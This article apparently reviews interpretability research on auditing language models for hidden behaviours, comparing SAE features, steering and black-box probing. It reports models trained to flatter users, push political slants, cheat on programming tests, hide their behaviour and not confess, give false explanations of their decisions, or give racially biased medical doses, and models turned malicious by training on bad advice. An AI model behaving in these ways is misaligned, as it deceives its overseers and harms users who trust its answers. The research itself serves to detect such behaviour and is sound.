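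In one case, transcripts suggested the same explanation. After the researchers trained o3-mini to give bad advice, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona or other characters familiar from jailbreaks. GPT-4o doesn't write out its reasoning, so the clue came from its features rather than its answers.

### Why the researchers had to change the feature

Up to this point, the feature could have been a by-product. A model that became malicious for some other reason might also activate a feature for malicious characters, just as the CoinRun network could represent a coin that the agent ignored.

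Steering experiments made this much less likely. When Wang and colleagues strengthened feature #10 in the original GPT-4o, the model gave misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil villain. Weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment. Strengthening #10 also led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while strengthening #31 did cause factual errors.

The evidence from weakening the feature is more relevant, since it comes from models that fine-tuning had changed. It isn't conclusive, because subtracting a fixed amount can push a feature below its normal level, which might suppress hostile answers whatever their cause. Strengthening #10 in the original model also made the model better at predicting the incorrect advice in the training data, but worse at predicting almost all the sets of correct advice, so fine-tuning on bad advice would tend to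 strengthen the feature.

When the researchers mixed correct and incorrect training data, feature #10 became more active with as little as 5% incorrect data, even though the models still scored 0% for misalignment on the standard test of behaviour. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was incorrect.

Conversely, some models trained on human-written text gave misaligned answers even though #10 was not very active. These models were often incoherent as well, and Wang and colleagues think their misaligned answers had a different cause. Still, low activation of this feature doesn't show that a model is safe.

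The researchers also had an easier task than most auditors, as they acknowledge, because they knew what the bad behaviour was and had prompts that produced it. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, #10 dropped to 58th place, though it and the three sarcasm features stayed in the top 75. Someone reading down that list would probably have noticed these four features, but couldn't have used steering to find out which ones mattered without a test for misalignment.

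### Thirteen sets of tools on 56 models

Sheshadri and colleagues avoided the problem of having too few teams by using a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. With 16 runs per model, each tool had 896 attempts:

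| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Many prefilled answers | 51.6% |
| Many messages written as the user | 53.2% |
| Many continuations of plain text | 58.0% |

For the last three tools, a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts so the investigator didn't have to. None of the three requires access to the audited model's internals. They worked best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and much of their advantage disappeared on the models that were hardest to audit.

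SAE features gave little benefit for any type of model. The investigator saw features from 50 general prompts, so a behaviour that appears only in certain situations might have left few traces in them. One exception was a model that was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The investigator discovered this in 8 of 16 runs with SAE features but only 1 of 16 with chat alone, because features about AI governance led it to ask about policy. However, two of the tools without internal access succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

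The summaries of test conversations shared a problem with policy summaries. Another program had held 106 conversations with each model and kept the 50 that seemed most concerning or bizarre. With the summaries, the investigator more often noticed that a model deferred to users (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone) but less often noticed that one strongly favored animal welfare (37, compared with 60). It also asked the model about a third as many questions of its own.

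Both kinds of evidence could also be accurate without helping the investigator. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general coding questions. For a model that grew more excited as a conversation continued, the summaries described exactly that behavior, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy.

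### Predicting a decision

A hidden behaviour can be hard to guess for many reasons, so Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, used a simpler task with exact answers. They trained 720 copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. A model might decide whether to buy a car, for example, from ten details of which only one to four mattered. An investigator saw ten decisions and had to predict others. Some of the models had learned to explain their rule truthfully, some gave a false explanation, and some had learned no explanation at all:

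| Evidence | No explanation | Truthful | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Decisions and the model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Decisions and SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Decisions and relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

Asking the model was the best method when its answers were true. SAE features made no real difference in any column. Relevance patching did help. It estimates how much each detail contributed to the decision.

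This difference makes sense because all ten details appear in every case, so features that represent them will be active whether or not the model uses them. When Zhong and colleagues tried to identify the relevant details from SAE features, they did no better than chance. Internal access therefore helped in this experiment only when the tool measured influence on the output.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behaviour that nobody had planted. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30. Their pipeline found and tested thousands of effects like this, mostly in real conversations.

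They then gave a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, one conversation and one proposed change to the prompt, and asked how likely the change was to affect the behaviour. In some trials it could also consult SAE features, an activation oracle, or a similar model trained to describe activations in words. None of these improved its predictions for either of the two models they studied. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

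The tools sometimes changed the investigator's mind, but they misled it about as much as they helped. Their output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. The written descriptions of activations included an explicit causal link for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect.

Karvonen and colleagues allowed only tools that read activations, because an investigator that could also alter them might come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. Their result therefore doesn't count against steering, which alters activations and had provided the strongest evidence about the toxic persona.

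### Features used to read transcripts

SAE features can come from a model other than the one under investigation. Researchers can give the investigated model's transcripts to a second language model and use the second model's features to label the text. Two comparisons did this, so both methods they compared were ways of reading transcripts.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested two methods of finding differences between pairs of models in their answers to 1,000 prompts. In one, a language model compared the answers and summarised recurring differences. In the other, a program looked for SAE features that were active more often in one model's answers. The results were about equally accurate on new prompts, but the summaries were more general. For two versions of Gemini, the language model found that one used more tables,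 while the SAE method found more pipe and hyphen characters, which form tables in plain text.

Both methods revealed that a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. Only the summaries included the fact that its answers were also far shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496. Neither method uncovered that another model had been trained to assume its user was female. This assumption hardly ever appeared in the answers, so no way of reading them could have revealed it. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's activations might have revealed it.

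The features did better in Yan, Yu and colleagues' *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a language model to play Diplomacy, a strategy game that depends on negotiation, and collected hypotheses about how its play changed during training. Three experts rated the hypotheses. Language models then judged which of two short excerpts came from later in training, with and without each hypothesis:

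| Source of the hypotheses | Experts' rating for helpfulness (0 to 1) | Hypotheses that improved the judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of transcripts | 0.90 | 3 of 14 (21%) |
| Single SAE features | 0.63 | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| Groups of similar SAE features | 0.85 | 26 of 29 (90%) |

The experts liked the summaries best, but few of the summaries were useful for this task. However, the task favours features, because an excerpt of 250 tokens can show the agent calling itself Napoleon but not a plan that unfolds over a whole game. It is also unclear which three summary hypotheses passed, since none of the six printed in the paper had a significant effect.

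In a further test with 32 people, results varied widely even for the feature hypotheses. A hypothesis about dividing the map into spheres of influence raised accuracy by 52 percentage points, while one about switching to foreign languages lowered it by 28. Only one of the summary hypotheses helped.

Features also helped Yan and colleagues decide which transcripts to read. The agent earned a small reward for each message, and one feature showed that it had begun to send duplicates. When they looked into this, they noticed that it was also writing duplicate diary entries, which earned it nothing.

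### How researchers planted the behaviour

Most of these comparisons rely on "model organisms", models that researchers train to behave in a certain way to test whether a tool detects it. Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 of them, each to show one of three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. The method still greatly affected how easily internal tools detected the habit. Detection was often harder when the researchers had worked the habit into the model's original training data, as might happen by accident. SAEs gave so little usable information that the researchers left them out of the main results.

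Whether internal tools help also depends on the kind of behaviour. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, gave 163 models one of three biases in answering medical questions. Some recommended lower doses for Asian patients, and others recommended more aggressive treatment for young ones. Adding any of three internal tools, including SAE features, improved results on the racial bias for an investigator that could already question the models and read their reasoning. On the age bias, one of the tools, steering towards honesty, made the investigator's conclusions worse. How well the investigator did without internal tools depended largely on how often a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79).
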